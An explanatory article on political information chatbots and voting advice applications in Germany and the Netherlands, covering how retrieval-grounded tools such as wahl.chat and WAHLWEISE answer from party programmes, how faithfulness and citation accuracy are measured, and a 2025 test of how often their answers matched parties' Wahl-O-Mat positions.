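# Political information from chatbots: grounding in party texts, steering, and how users judge the answers

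## What political information chatbots do and how their answers can be checked

Political information chatbots answer questions about parties, policies and elections in ordinary language. Voters use them to find out what a party plans, to compare two parties, and sometimes to ask which one to vote for. Voting advice applications (VAAs), an older kind of online tool, have served some of the same purposes since the 1990s. A VAA compares a user's responses to a list of policy statements with the parties' positions and ranks the parties by how closely they match.

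In February 2025, shortly before the federal election, a German voter might have wanted to know whether the FDP, a free-market liberal party, would let people keep installing heating systems that run entirely on gas or oil. Wahl-O-Mat, the VAA of the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), had a statement on exactly this, and the FDP had marked it "agree". The voter could also have asked wahl.chat, a chatbot built on party programmes, the documents in which parties set out their plans before an election. When Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked it this question in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, it answered that the FDP could be opposed, based on the party's support for climate-friendly technology and emissions trading. A third option was a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has no fixed set of political documents to draw on and answers from its training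 or from a web search.

So two tools gave opposite answers to one question. To decide between them, the voter needs to know where each answer came from.

### How a voting advice application works

The first VAA, the Dutch StemWijzer, began in 1989 as a booklet with 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table, according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*. Voters did the sums themselves. The bpb adopted the idea for Wahl-O-Mat in 2002.

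3pc's *In use millions of times*, an account by the tool's designers, describes how a new Wahl-O-Mat is made, starting about three months before the election. The bpb invites 20 to 25 young and first-time voters to a workshop, where they draft 80 to 100 statements from the party programmes and current debates, with experts on hand. The parties then mark each draft "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can add a short justification. Political scientists check the replies and ask parties to revise any that contain discrepancies. The positions and reasons still come from the parties alone, according to the bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026). A second workshop cuts the list to 38 statements. For the 2025 federal election, all 29 parties with a registered state list replied, according to deutschland.de's *Bundestag election* (2025).

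The second workshop prefers statements on which the parties split, because a demand that every party supports would not help anyone tell them apart. A chatbot test built from the 38 statements, like the one by Dormuth and colleagues, therefore covers contested subjects, and its scores may not carry over to subjects on which the parties are vague or broadly agree.

The user works through the same statements, can skip any of them and can mark some as especially important. The arithmetic is in the bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party earns 2 points where its reply matches the user's, 1 point where only one of the two is neutral, and 0 where one agrees and the other disagrees. For a statement that the user has marked as important, these become 4, 2 and 0. Skipped statements drop out. Then:

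match (%) = points the party earned ÷ highest possible points × 100

In the bpb's worked example, a user answers 36 statements, skips two and gives seven of the answers double weight, so the highest possible total is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86. Four parties earn 29, 49, 54 and 34 points, or 33.7, 57.0, 62.8 and 39.5 percent, and the third party ranks first. Without the double weights, the same answers would produce 37.5, 54.2, 62.5 and 43.1 percent, in the same order. When the parties' scores are closer, the weights can matter more. Since 2021 users have been able to change a weight or an answer afterwards and see how the ranking changes, and small changes can be enough to reorder it, as Marschall and Schrenk (2021) point out in *Der Wahl-O-Mat im „Superwahljahr“*.

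Marschall helps develop the tool and Schrenk works for the bpb, but both are open about its limits. Its 38 statements cover only part of politics and may miss the issue a user cares about most. Users can give a statement extra weight, but they can't choose how much. The calculation also leaves out the candidates' personalities and tactical questions, such as whether a small party has any chance of entering parliament. For these reasons, the bpb insists that the result is not a recommendation.

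Some VAAs require more than a party's own word for its positions. *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026) explains that parties write their own positions for StemWijzer, but for its Dutch rival Kieskompas they direct the developers to documents in which the positions appear.

Voting advice tools have a very large audience. People used Wahl-O-Mat 26 million times before Germany's 2025 federal election, up from 21.3 million in 2021 (bpb, *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich*, 2025). In September 2026, the version for the state election in Saxony-Anhalt passed one million uses, about twice the figure of ten years earlier. In the Netherlands, voters completed StemWijzer more than 8 million times for the 2025 parliamentary election (ProDemos, *Jaarverslag 2025*, 2026), down from 9.1 million in 2023 (ProDemos,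 *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd*, 2025). These figures count uses rather than people, since one person can use a tool several times. Marschall and Schrenk estimate that 20 to 25 percent of eligible German voters consult Wahl-O-Mat when the bpb offers a version.

These users cannot ask questions. Wahl-O-Mat deliberately offers no explanations while people are answering, so as not to influence them, but many users need explanations. Van Veggel and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Kamoen and Holleman, in which 60 voters thought aloud as they filled in a VAA. The voters often did not know what a term meant or what the current rules were. They rarely looked it up, and disproportionately often chose a neutral or no-opinion answer, which makes the resulting advice less valid. This is the practical reason for adding a chatbot to a VAA or replacing the VAA with one.

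### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. To answer a question, the model repeats that prediction, adding one word or piece of a word each time. This procedure does not look up facts. An answer about the FDP's heating policy is likely to be accurate if the training text held plenty of accurate material on it, but will be just as fluent if the material was thin or old. Chatbots also usually choose among the likely words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. For this reason, Dormuth and colleagues put each statement to the general models five times.

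Before the conversation starts, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that the user usually does not see. For a political chatbot, these instructions might require the model to use a neutral tone and politely decline to say whom to vote for. They might also require it to say something favorable about one party.

Tools such as wahl.chat and its German counterpart WAHLWEISE add grounding. Their software gives the model passages from the party programmes along with the question, so that it can use them as well as what it learned in training.

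Unlike Wahl-O-Mat, chatbots have no public counter for political questions, so the figures come from surveys. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers from AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to seek advice on candidates, parties or election issues from ChatGPT or a similar tool. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10 percent thought it likely, 13 percent answered "maybe" and 77 percent thought it unlikely. The "likely" share was 17.2 percent among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9 percent among those aged 55 and over. AlgoSoc extrapolates to roughly 1.8 million citizens, which looks too high because it is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. But AlgoSoc also notes that some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit to the habit, and a stated likelihood is not a record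 of use.

About half of US adults used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users did so to search for information, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is roughly a fifth of all US adults, but the figure covers searches on every subject, not just politics.

### Faithful, accurate, even-handed

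Discussions of whether a political chatbot is "reliable" or "neutral" tend to conflate three qualities. Faithfulness means that an answer contains only what the supplied passages support. Positional accuracy means that it gives the party's position, as judged against a named standard. Even-handedness means that opposing parties get answers of the same quality, tone and depth.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A voter asks where Party A and Party B stand on new gas boilers, and the software gives the model two passages. The first is Party A's proposal to end sales by 2030 and give a grant to every household that has to switch, but it comes by mistake from the party's programme of four years ago. The second, from Party B's current programme, is a proposal to end sales by 2028 and give those households a loan. Party A has since changed its position, and in this year's questionnaire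 it supports keeping new gas boilers legal, while Party B opposes this.

Suppose the chatbot answers: "Party B will end sales by 2028 and offer every household that has to switch a loan. Party A: 2030." The answer is faithful, since the passages support every word. But it gives Party A a position the party has dropped, and it leaves out the grant while mentioning the loan.

Now suppose the chatbot answers, "Party A sensibly wants to keep new gas boilers legal, while Party B wants to force everyone to give them up." Both positions match the questionnaire, so the answer has positional accuracy. It is not faithful, because the passage on Party A suggests the opposite position, so the model must have drawn on its training. It is also not even-handed, because it praises one party and criticizes the other.

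A third possible answer is "Party A would ban new gas boilers next year and cut the tax on electricity. Party B would keep them legal and cut the tax on heat pumps." Both positions are wrong, and neither passage supports them, even though the answer is even-handed and gives each party one calm sentence with one measure to soften the effect.

A voter who sees only the answer has a fair chance of noticing the jab in the second answer but almost no chance of noticing what is wrong with the third. Links to sources help with faithfulness, but a link in the first answer would not reveal the problem, because it would lead to a real programme that contains the promise. The actual wahl.chat reply on heating lacked positional accuracy when measured against the FDP's own answer to Wahl-O-Mat. Whether it was also unfaithful depends on which passages the model was given.

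### Three yardsticks for a party's position

A party's programme is the obvious text to check a chatbot's answers against. The party wrote it, and it is public, so anyone can verify a quotation. But parties write programmes to win votes, so they leave out awkward subjects and are vague about others. A programme may not address a given question at all.

Questionnaires that parties fill in themselves, as in Wahl-O-Mat, solve that problem by making the party choose an answer, but they reduce complicated positions to one of three options. Parties may also choose answers to influence how they match with users. *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* (Gatti, 2026) cites research suggesting that parties place themselves strategically.

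In an expert survey, political scientists place each party on a scale and the organisers average their judgements. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which dates from 1999, is the best known in Europe. Experts can draw on interviews, votes in parliament and disputes within the party, none of which appear in a programme. They know less about small and new parties, and their own preferences may bias their judgements.

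*Three sides of the same coin* (Ferreira da Silva et al., 2023) compared three such yardsticks across 28 countries and the European elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019. They were the Chapel Hill survey, the Europe-wide VAA euandi, and the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders sort the sentences of party programmes by subject and direction. The table gives the correlations over all three elections, where 1 would mean that two sources place the parties in exactly the same pattern and 0 that their placements are unrelated.

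| Dimension | VAA and experts | VAA and programmes | Experts and programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Socially liberal–conservative | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| For or against EU integration | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The programme measure differs from the others partly because of how researchers turn text into a number. For the EU, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues took the share of a programme's sentences that favour integration and subtracted the share that oppose it. This score reflects emphasis as well as position, so a party that demands to leave the EU in one sentence lands near the middle, while a party that complains about the EU for three pages lands at the hostile end. Someone who reads that one sentence, or a chatbot that receives it as a passage, may get the party's position right even though the score gets it wrong.

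The high agreement between the VAA and the experts should also be given less weight, because expert judgement went into both sets of positions. In euandi the parties could place themselves, but country experts checked each placement against documents and decided alone where a party did not take part or the two sides could not agree. In 2019 only 54 percent of the parties took part. The positions in Wahl-O-Mat, by contrast, are the parties' own. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, by Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, comes closer to testing what party people themselves report, because it uses a survey of party elites. On the general left–right scale, the elites and the experts again agreed more with each other than with the programmes. On the EU, no source was clearly more valid than the others.

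The disagreement can be much larger on single issues. Gatti used 2014 data on 60 parties in 12 Western European countries to calculate, from each source, how far each party stood from its own voters. The correlation between the expert-based and VAA-based figures ranged from 0.27 on the environment to 0.72 on EU integration. The correlation between the programme-based and VAA-based figures was 0.63 on EU integration, 0.01 on gender issues and −0.09 on redistribution. Euandi's users were self-selected, but that seems to explain little of the gap, because weighting them by age, gender and education to resemble the parties' voters in a representative survey did not meaningfully improve the agreement. The expert-based and programme-based figures used the same voter survey and still correlated at −0.11 on redistribution, so the difference there lies in where the sources place the parties. Gatti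 also found that the programme-based figures were further from the VAA's when programmes contained little about the five issues, and that the expert-based figures were further from the VAA's when the experts disagreed among themselves.

A chatbot can report a party's programme correctly and still contradict the same party's answer to a questionnaire. Its error rate against any single source will therefore include some cases in which the sources disagree with each other. Expert surveys do little to settle these cases because they place parties on broad scales and don't record positions on single measures, such as a ban on gas boilers.

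## How a chatbot answers from party programmes

A grounded chatbot has to find the few sentences relevant to a question in a long and often difficult party programme before it can report what the party plans. In *Electify*, a 2025 talk about the chatbot they built for German voters, Liedl, Neifer and Nowak put the average programme for that year's federal election at 73 pages. The programmes scored about 7 on a readability index from 0 to 20, making them harder to read than Wikipedia, at 11.

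Chatbots that answer from party programmes usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a form of grounding in which software first searches the party texts and passes only what it finds to the model. Giving the model every programme with every question would be slow and expensive. A model that summarises a long text can also leave things out, as Martin Schiele, one of the people behind the chatbot WAHLWEISE, said in heise online's *Electorally* in 2024.

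### Collecting the texts and cutting them up

The developers first choose which texts to include. Electify covers only parties that already sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Its earlier version, for the 2024 European election, also searched parliamentary debates. Liedl and colleagues explain that debates are harder for a model to interpret because a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of the words in the transcript. Wahl.chat's collection includes other party documents as well as programmes, according to *Wahl.chat*, an article from TUM, the Munich university where three of the chatbot's five developers studied.

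A party can publish its programme in several versions. The University of Hohenheim's *Wahlprogramm Check RLP 2026*, a review of the programmes for the state election in Rhineland-Palatinate, lists short versions from three parties and plain-language versions from four. A short version is easier to search but answers fewer questions. Parties also publish drafts and early summaries. An example in the public code of wahl.chat links to a short programme of the BSW, a party founded in 2024, dated two months before the federal election. When a fuller text appears, someone has to replace the old one with it.

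The software then extracts the text from the PDF files. This was easy for Electify, because the German programmes had no tables or odd layouts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, took the positions of 15 British and Northern Irish parties from their 2024 manifestos. It converted the PDFs to images and used a text-recognition model, DeepSeek-OCR, to read them. If this step loses a "not" or mixes up two columns, every answer that uses the passage can repeat the mistake.

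Electify then cuts the programmes into passages of 1,000 characters. Liedl and colleagues call this very large for a RAG system but say it worked best because political statements depend so much on context. Neighbouring passages overlap, so a sentence on the boundary is more likely to stay whole in one of them. Gudiño-Rosero tried passages of 750, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 750 tokens come to roughly 3,000 characters of English, so even the shortest of these passages were about three times as long as Electify's. The length made little difference to the results. In the rare cases where it did, Gudiño-Rosero read the passages and decided by hand.

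In principle, passages that are too short or too long cause problems. A short passage can separate a promise ("We will abolish the levy") from its condition ("once the budget is balanced"). A long one may cover pensions, childcare and housing at once, so it is a mediocre match for a question about any one of them. WAHLWEISE avoids some of these problems by dividing the programmes by theme. Electify's developers agree that splitting the text at section headings would be an obvious improvement, but they built the tool on the side while working full-time.

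### Finding the right passages

An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list of the same length, and the software compares it with the list for each passage. The standard measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each with *n* numbers:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) ÷ (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ²))

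If each text had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but the calculation is the same. The score depends only on the directions of the two lists, so doubling every number in one of them doesn't change it.

A high score means that two texts are similar, mostly in subject and partly in style, but they may still disagree. For example, "The state should subsidise wind power" and "The state should stop subsidising wind power" are likely to score as very similar. A passage with a high score may also not answer the question.

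Suppose a voter asks, "Does Party C want to raise the retirement age above 67?" The software scores three passages from the party's programme (all of this is invented):

| Score | Passage |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | "Many people worry about a higher retirement age. We take this seriously and will keep pensions secure for every generation." |
| 0.79 | "Anyone who chooses to work past the retirement age of 67 should pay no tax on the extra earnings." |
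| 0.41 | "To bring down the national debt, we will cut subsidies, sell state shareholdings and, from 2031, pay full pensions only from the age of 68." |

The software keeps the top two and drops the third, which is the only one that settles the question. That passage scores badly because most of it is about the budget and the phrase "retirement age" never appears. The model then writes:

"No, Party C wants to keep the retirement age at 67. It promises secure pensions for every generation and would let people who choose to work longer keep their extra earnings tax-free."

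The answer reads well, and any links would lead to real passages in the right programme. A stricter instruction might have produced "The passages do not settle whether Party C would raise the retirement age." That would be true, but many voters would take it to mean that the party has no such plan. "The programme does not address this" would be false, but the model could not detect the error because its input contained only two passages from the programme.

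One remedy is to keep more passages. Electify retrieves the ten most similar, at the price of more irrelevant text in front of the model. It also applies a second step, maximal marginal relevance, which penalises passages that repeat what the software has already selected. In its usual form, the software picks the best match first and then gives each remaining passage a new score:

new score = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any passage already selected

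The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5, the second passage on pensions has a similarity of 0.70 to the first, and the budget passage has a similarity of 0.15 to it. The second passage on pensions then scores 0.5 × 0.79 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.045, and the budget passage scores 0.5 × 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. The budget passage takes second place, and the model can answer correctly. Liedl and colleagues found that this step improved Electify. They attribute this to broad questions, such as what to do about the economy, which would otherwise bring up many near-duplicates. On a narrow question, the same penalty can replace a useful second passage with an irrelevant one.

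The wording of the question also affects the search. Liedl and colleagues point out that "What the hell is wrong with…" and "What is your opinion on…" have different embeddings even when the subject is the same. The language of the question seems to matter less. Electify's English version searches the German text with the English question, and its developers saw only a slight loss in performance.

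Gudiño-Rosero's list of policy questions contains nearly the same question three times, and the recorded party positions changed completely with the wording. When the question was whether parents should be able to "withdraw their children from sex education", the model recorded Reform UK and the Ulster Unionists as in favour and the other 13 parties as unknown. For "opt out of sex education for their children", it recorded only the Conservatives as in favour. For "opt their children out of sex education", the only recorded position was opposition from People Before Profit, a left-wing party in Ireland. The manifestos were the same each time, so the differences must come from the search or from the model's reading of what it found. The length of the passages, by contrast, barely affected the results as a whole.

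Programmes of very different lengths create another problem. The FDP's programme in Rhineland-Palatinate, the longest of that election, has about 58,900 words according to the University of Hohenheim, or roughly 400 passages of 1,000 characters each. heise online mentions a three-page flyer as the kind of document that could not contain answers to every question put to WAHLWEISE. Such a flyer might make ten passages. If the software ranks the passages of all parties in one list and keeps the best few, the FDP has about forty times as many chances to appear. Searching each party's text separately and taking the same number of passages from each prevents this. But ten passages would be the entire flyer, including any unrelated subjects, so the model would still have much weaker material on the small party.

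### Writing the answer

The software then combines the standing instructions, the user's question and the selected passages into a prompt. The instructions often take longer to get right than the search. Schiele's team went through 60 to 70 versions before WAHLWEISE reliably reported only what the programmes contained. In *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide*, one of wahl.chat's developers told Huber that its instructions ban judgemental adjectives.

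If the instructions only ask for a party's position, the model will usually supply one, whether or not the passages contain it. Liedl and colleagues show this with a joke statement that the state should ban linting tools (programs that check the style of computer code). No party has a policy on this, but with a basic prompt the model still generated the answer that the party was committed to a liberal culture of debate and opposed linting because it restricted personal development. An equally baseless answer about a real subject, such as fishing quotas, would be much harder to spot.

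Programmes also leave out many real subjects. Schiele's team at first used Wahl-O-Mat statements as a guide, but did not always find concrete answers to them in the programmes. In Gudiño-Rosero's results, 13 of the 15 parties have no recorded position on banning pesticides to protect bees, and none has one on forcing schools to have a uniform policy.

An instruction to abstain reduces invented answers, but it also blocks some good ones. Liedl and colleagues tested prompts that differed only in how strictly they told the model to refuse when it was unsure. With no such instruction, the model never refused. The stricter the wording, the more often it refused and the fewer unsupported statements it made. With the prompt they chose, Electify declined 15 percent of the test questions and reached a faithfulness of 99 percent. Many users complained about the refusals, but the developers thought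 misinformation was worse in a tool that informs voters. That seems right, provided that the refusals do not mainly affect questions about certain parties, since the tool would then treat parties unequally even if its answers were accurate.

Electify's results got worse when the prompt named the party. Liedl and colleagues suspect that the model then relies on what it learned about the party in training, which may be out of date. WAHLWEISE replaces party names with aliases for the same reason. Aliases are only a partial fix, since a model may still recognise a party from its slogans.

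Gudiño-Rosero took the opposite approach. The prompt begins "Imagine you are the official director of" the party, and the model must reply with a single digit: 1 if the document shows that the party agrees with the proposal, 0 if it disagrees, and 2 if its position is unknown according to the document. On at least one question, the model apparently did not answer from general knowledge, although a role like this could easily lead it to do so. It recorded the Liberal Democrats' position on Scottish independence as unknown, even though the party campaigned against independence in the 2014 referendum.

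That "unknown" is ambiguous, because the model returns a 2 both when the manifesto contains nothing on the subject and when the search has missed the relevant passage. The other two digits can rest on an inference that readers can't see. For example, ten parties are listed as opposing the idea that the government should "spend less money on education and more on prisons". Few manifestos are likely to discuss that trade-off, so the model has probably combined separate promises about schools and prisons. The conclusion is reasonable, but the parties may never have stated it. A written answer gives readers a chance to notice such an inference.

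A yes-or-no question can lead a chatbot to make the same kind of guess. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) tested wahl.chat and WAHLWEISE on statements from Wahl-O-Mat, using two wordings. One gave the options that a party was in favour, opposed or neutral. The other gave only agreement or disagreement, with no middle option for a party whose programme is vague.

The software stores the file and page number of every passage so that it can cite sources. Electify can therefore send a reader to the right page of the PDF, and it also displays the passages that the model received. Linking a passage to a particular sentence is less reliable. Some tools only list everything the search found. Others have the model insert a marker after each sentence. The model predicts these markers word by word, like the rest of the text, so it can attach a genuine passage to a sentence that the passage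 does not support. In the retirement example, a link after "Party C wants to keep the retirement age at 67" would lead to the passage on tax-free earnings. Because that passage mentions 67, a reader in a hurry may accept it as support for the claim.

Filters can reject abusive or irrelevant questions before the search, or catch an answer that recommends a party afterwards. It is hard to decide what they should block in politics. TU Dortmund's test included questions based on the subjects that Germany's domestic intelligence service covers, such as what each party thinks of fascism. A filter that blocks the word "fascism" would stop a reasonable question. Without a filter, the model might give an answer with no basis in the programmes, because many of them will contain little on the subject. Schiele encouraged young people to try to get nonsense out of WAHLWEISE and admits that no system can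 be completely secure. Even adding a label can mean treating parties differently, as when Electify adds a small disclaimer for the AfD, a far-right party.

### How the tools differ

The same basic method can produce quite different tools. The table compares four chatbots with Gudiño-Rosero's procedure, which is for researchers rather than voters.

| Tool | Texts it searches | What goes in | What comes out |
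|---|---|---|---|
| wahl.chat | Programmes and other party documents, plus a separate web search for context | A question to one or more parties | A written answer with links to the sources |
| WAHLWEISE | Programmes, divided by theme | A question, or the user's own views in a quiz | Reworded excerpts with a source |
| Electify | Programmes (in 2024 also parliamentary debates) | A question and a choice of parties | One summary per party, in random order, with page links |
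| VotingAid | Programmes | A topic and the user's opinion on it | Parties in order of percentage agreement, with links to chapters |
| Gudiño-Rosero | 15 party manifestos from 2024 | A fixed policy question | 1, 0 or 2 |

In wahl.chat, users put a question to one party or select several to compare. The tool launched with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and separately from the programmes it uses the search service Perplexity to find news reports and other background. TUM's *wahl.chat*, published a few days before the 2025 election, explains that the tool uses news sources to assess whether a promise is realistic and compares the party's statements with its votes in the Bundestag. This is useful to a voter who wants to know whether the country could afford a tax cut. But the reader has to distinguish the party's own statement that it plans to cut the tax from the assessment that the cut would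 be hard to finance. That assessment comes from whichever articles the search found, so it has all the problems of answers drawn from the open web.

WAHLWEISE started with the 2024 state elections in Saxony and Thuringia and ran on Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Its quiz hides the party names from both the user and the model. Electify has an option to hide party names in its summaries, so that users can decide whether they like a position before they see whose it is. WAHLWEISE doesn't compare parties directly, so users who want a comparison have to ask the same question for each party.

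VotingAid comes closest to a voting advice application. In *VotingAid*, Mahn and Abbas describe how a user enters a subject and an opinion, and how GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then works from the programme sections that the search has found. In their example, the user believes that the state should support renewable energy, and the tool shows 100 percent agreement with both the Greens and the Left. Mahn and Abbas give no formula for this number, which is less precise than it looks. Anyone can recalculate a Wahl-O-Mat percentage from the published answers. VotingAid also has a button that repeats the analysis, to reassure users that the result is objective, but an identical second result would show only that the tool is consistent, not that it is right. Mahn and Abbas did not test the accuracy of its answers or how people used it, and they leave user evaluations to future work.

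The clearest changes for 2026 are in wahl.chat. Its first version covered a single election. The later code handles each election separately, with its own parties, suggested questions and texts, and includes data files for the state election in Baden-Württemberg and the local election in Munich. This should prevent the software from answering a question about state schools with a passage from a federal programme. The developers archived the code on 8 February 2026, a month before both elections. Archived code is read-only, but a website can keep running from it, so it is unclear whether voters could still use the service in March. The same group has also published *wahl-agent*, an experimental chatbot meant to get users to think actively about politics.

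There is less evidence of work on the other three for 2026. Electify ran for the European election of 2024 and the federal election of 2025. WAHLWEISE was still answering questions in February 2025, when TU Dortmund tested it. VotingAid's paper dates from a conference in May 2025, although the proceedings were not published until June 2026. Parties have also begun to offer their own chatbots. The Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate had one in 2026 that answered questions about their programme in several languages. It may be as well grounded as the independent tools, but it is also campaign material.

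Cost may explain why some of these services run only around elections. The developer of wahl.chat told Huber that its daily running cost rose from about €250 to nearly €500 in the first weeks, and that donations had to cover it. By then, more than 150,000 people had used the tool, according to TUM. Electify spent only around €100 in total to answer some 15,000 questions, partly because its developers used free credits from cloud companies.

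### Measuring faithfulness and citation support

To measure faithfulness, an evaluator breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each one against the passages that the model received:

faithfulness = claims that the passages support ÷ all claims in the answer

The answer about Party C claims that the party would keep the retirement age at 67, promises secure pensions, and would make extra earnings tax-free. The passages support the second and third claims, so the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the model had left out the first claim, the score would have been 1, but the voter would still not have learned that Party C plans to pay full pensions only from 68.

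This is why developers also measure the search on its own. Electify's team used context relevancy, the share of the retrieved passages that are relevant to the question, to compare embedding models. In the Party C example, both retrieved passages are about the retirement age, so the search could score 2 out of 2 on this measure too. The failure only becomes visible with a different measure, recall:

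recall = needed passages that the search found ÷ all needed passages

Recall here is 0 out of 1, because the tool missed the one relevant passage. Recall takes more work to measure than the other scores, since someone has to read the whole programme and mark the passages that each question needs. A tool can score very well on relevancy and faithfulness and still regularly miss the sentence that decides the answer.

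Checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long, so developers often use a second language model to check them. Liedl and colleagues did this and found the resulting scores unstable and hard to reproduce. One alternative is a smaller model trained only to detect whether one text follows from another, which can be set up to give the same result for the same pair of texts every time. With either method, people should check a sample of the claims themselves to measure how often the automatic result is wrong.

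Even people will disagree about whether a political text supports a claim. If a programme promises to "examine" a wealth tax, a strict judge would say this doesn't support the claim that the party wants one, while a lenient judge would say it does. The choice between strict and lenient judging can change the score more than any improvement to the software. It can also favour some parties if cautious wording is more common in some programmes than in others.

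Electify's 99 percent faithfulness score means that, as far as an automatic judge could tell, the model added very little to the passages it received. It does not measure positional accuracy or what the answers left out. It should be read alongside the 15 percent of questions that the tool declined, because a chatbot can raise its faithfulness score by refusing difficult questions.

Citations need their own check, since a claim can have support somewhere in the retrieved passages while its link leads to the wrong one. Evaluators commonly use two numbers:

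citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose the first sentence about Party C, on keeping the retirement age at 67, cites the passage on tax-free earnings, and the second sentence cites both retrieved passages. Only the second sentence has full support, so citation recall is 1 ÷ 2. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 2 ÷ 3. Both numbers have to be reported because a chatbot that attaches every passage to every sentence could get high recall, but its precision would be low and the reader would have to search through all the links.

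Even when a citation passes both tests, the model may not have taken its answer from the cited passage. Models learn a great deal about large parties in training, so a model could write a sentence from memory and then cite a passage that happens to support it. To check for this, an evaluator can change a detail in a copy of the programme, such as raising the proposed minimum wage from €15 to €17, and ask the question again. If the answer is still €15, the model did not take the figure from the passage, and its answers may be out of date after a party changes its policy.

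## How closely grounded chatbots match the parties' stated positions

Dormuth and colleagues tested how often grounded chatbots misstate a party's position by comparing answers from wahl.chat and WAHLWEISE with the parties' own replies to Wahl-O-Mat. They ran the test in February 2025, while voters were using both tools to prepare for the German federal election on the 23rd.

### The test before the 2025 German election

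The researchers asked where five parties stood on each of the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. The parties were the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, which had governed together after the 2021 election, and the two strongest opposition parties in the polls, the CDU/CSU and the AfD. The researchers left out the Left Party and the BSW, so the results provide little evidence about smaller or newer parties.

The team asked each question in both wordings, the first with a neutral option and the second without, for a total of 38 × 5 × 2 = 380 answers per tool. Wahl-O-Mat came out on 6 February, and the team finished with wahl.chat by the 11th and WAHLWEISE by the 13th.

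Wahl.chat's answer differed from the party's reply in 25 percent of cases, or about 95 answers. It gave the opposite position in 5.53 percent of cases, which fits 21 answers out of 380. In the other 74 or so, the chatbot either presented a party as neutral when the party had taken a side or chose a side for a party that had marked "neutral". These differences over neutrality made up 18 percent of the answers to the first wording and 21 percent of the answers to the second.

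Answers differed from the party's stated position most often for the Greens (32 percent) and least often for the AfD (21 percent). With 76 answers per party, that is about 24 differences against 16, a gap that could be due to chance. The opposite answers were more concentrated, with the FDP and the CDU accounting for six each of the 21.

Four of those 12 came from a single statement, that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels such as gas or oil. Both parties had agreed with it, but wahl.chat gave the opposite position for each of them in both wordings. It said the FDP "could be opposed" because the party supports innovative and climate-friendly heating, is open to all technologies and relies on emissions trading.

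The conclusion doesn't follow, because a party can promote heat pumps without wanting to ban gas boilers. "Openness to technology" is a common phrase in German politics for letting people and companies choose their own technology, so it suggests that the FDP would keep gas boilers legal. Emissions trading also suggests this, because it makes burning gas more expensive instead of forbidding it. The model seems to have missed the word "allowed" and addressed whether the party likes "the exclusive use of fossil fuels" instead of what the law should permit. The answer was therefore unfaithful as well as inaccurate, even if all three premises came straight from the programme.

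In the first wording, the word "could" might alert a careful reader that wahl.chat was guessing. In the second, wahl.chat put "No." before the same text, which turned the guess into a flat statement.

The two wordings rarely produced outright contradictory answers, but they did on the AfD's position on facial recognition at train stations. Asked with the first wording, wahl.chat said that the party rejects the technology because it wants to keep surveillance to a minimum. Asked with the second, it said that the party calls for modern search technology and electronic surveillance, which could include facial recognition. A party's programme can contain both demands. If the AfD's does, the answer depended on which demand the software found or the model emphasised, and a voter who asked only once would not have learned of the other.

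### Why WAHLWEISE did worse

WAHLWEISE differed from the parties' replies in about 205 of its 380 answers (54 percent). With both wordings combined, the rate for individual parties ranged from 50 to 62 percent. The party rates ranged from 50 to 74 percent with the first wording and from 42 to 53 percent with the second, a much larger difference than for wahl.chat.

Part of this comes from how the team counted answers. The team recorded "neutral" if WAHLWEISE answered that a party had no clear position, reported that it lacked context, or refused the question. A "neutral" answer counted as a difference if the party had taken a side. The tool's topic filter blocked the statement on abortion for all five parties, so this statement alone could have added ten "neutral" answers.

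When the researchers changed the wording of the question, WAHLWEISE switched to disagreement for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement. Its earlier answer had been neutral for 84 of these and agreement for 15. No combination moved away from disagreement. The filter doesn't explain these changes. The programmes were the same throughout, so more than half of the positions WAHLWEISE reported depended on whether the question mentioned a neutral option.

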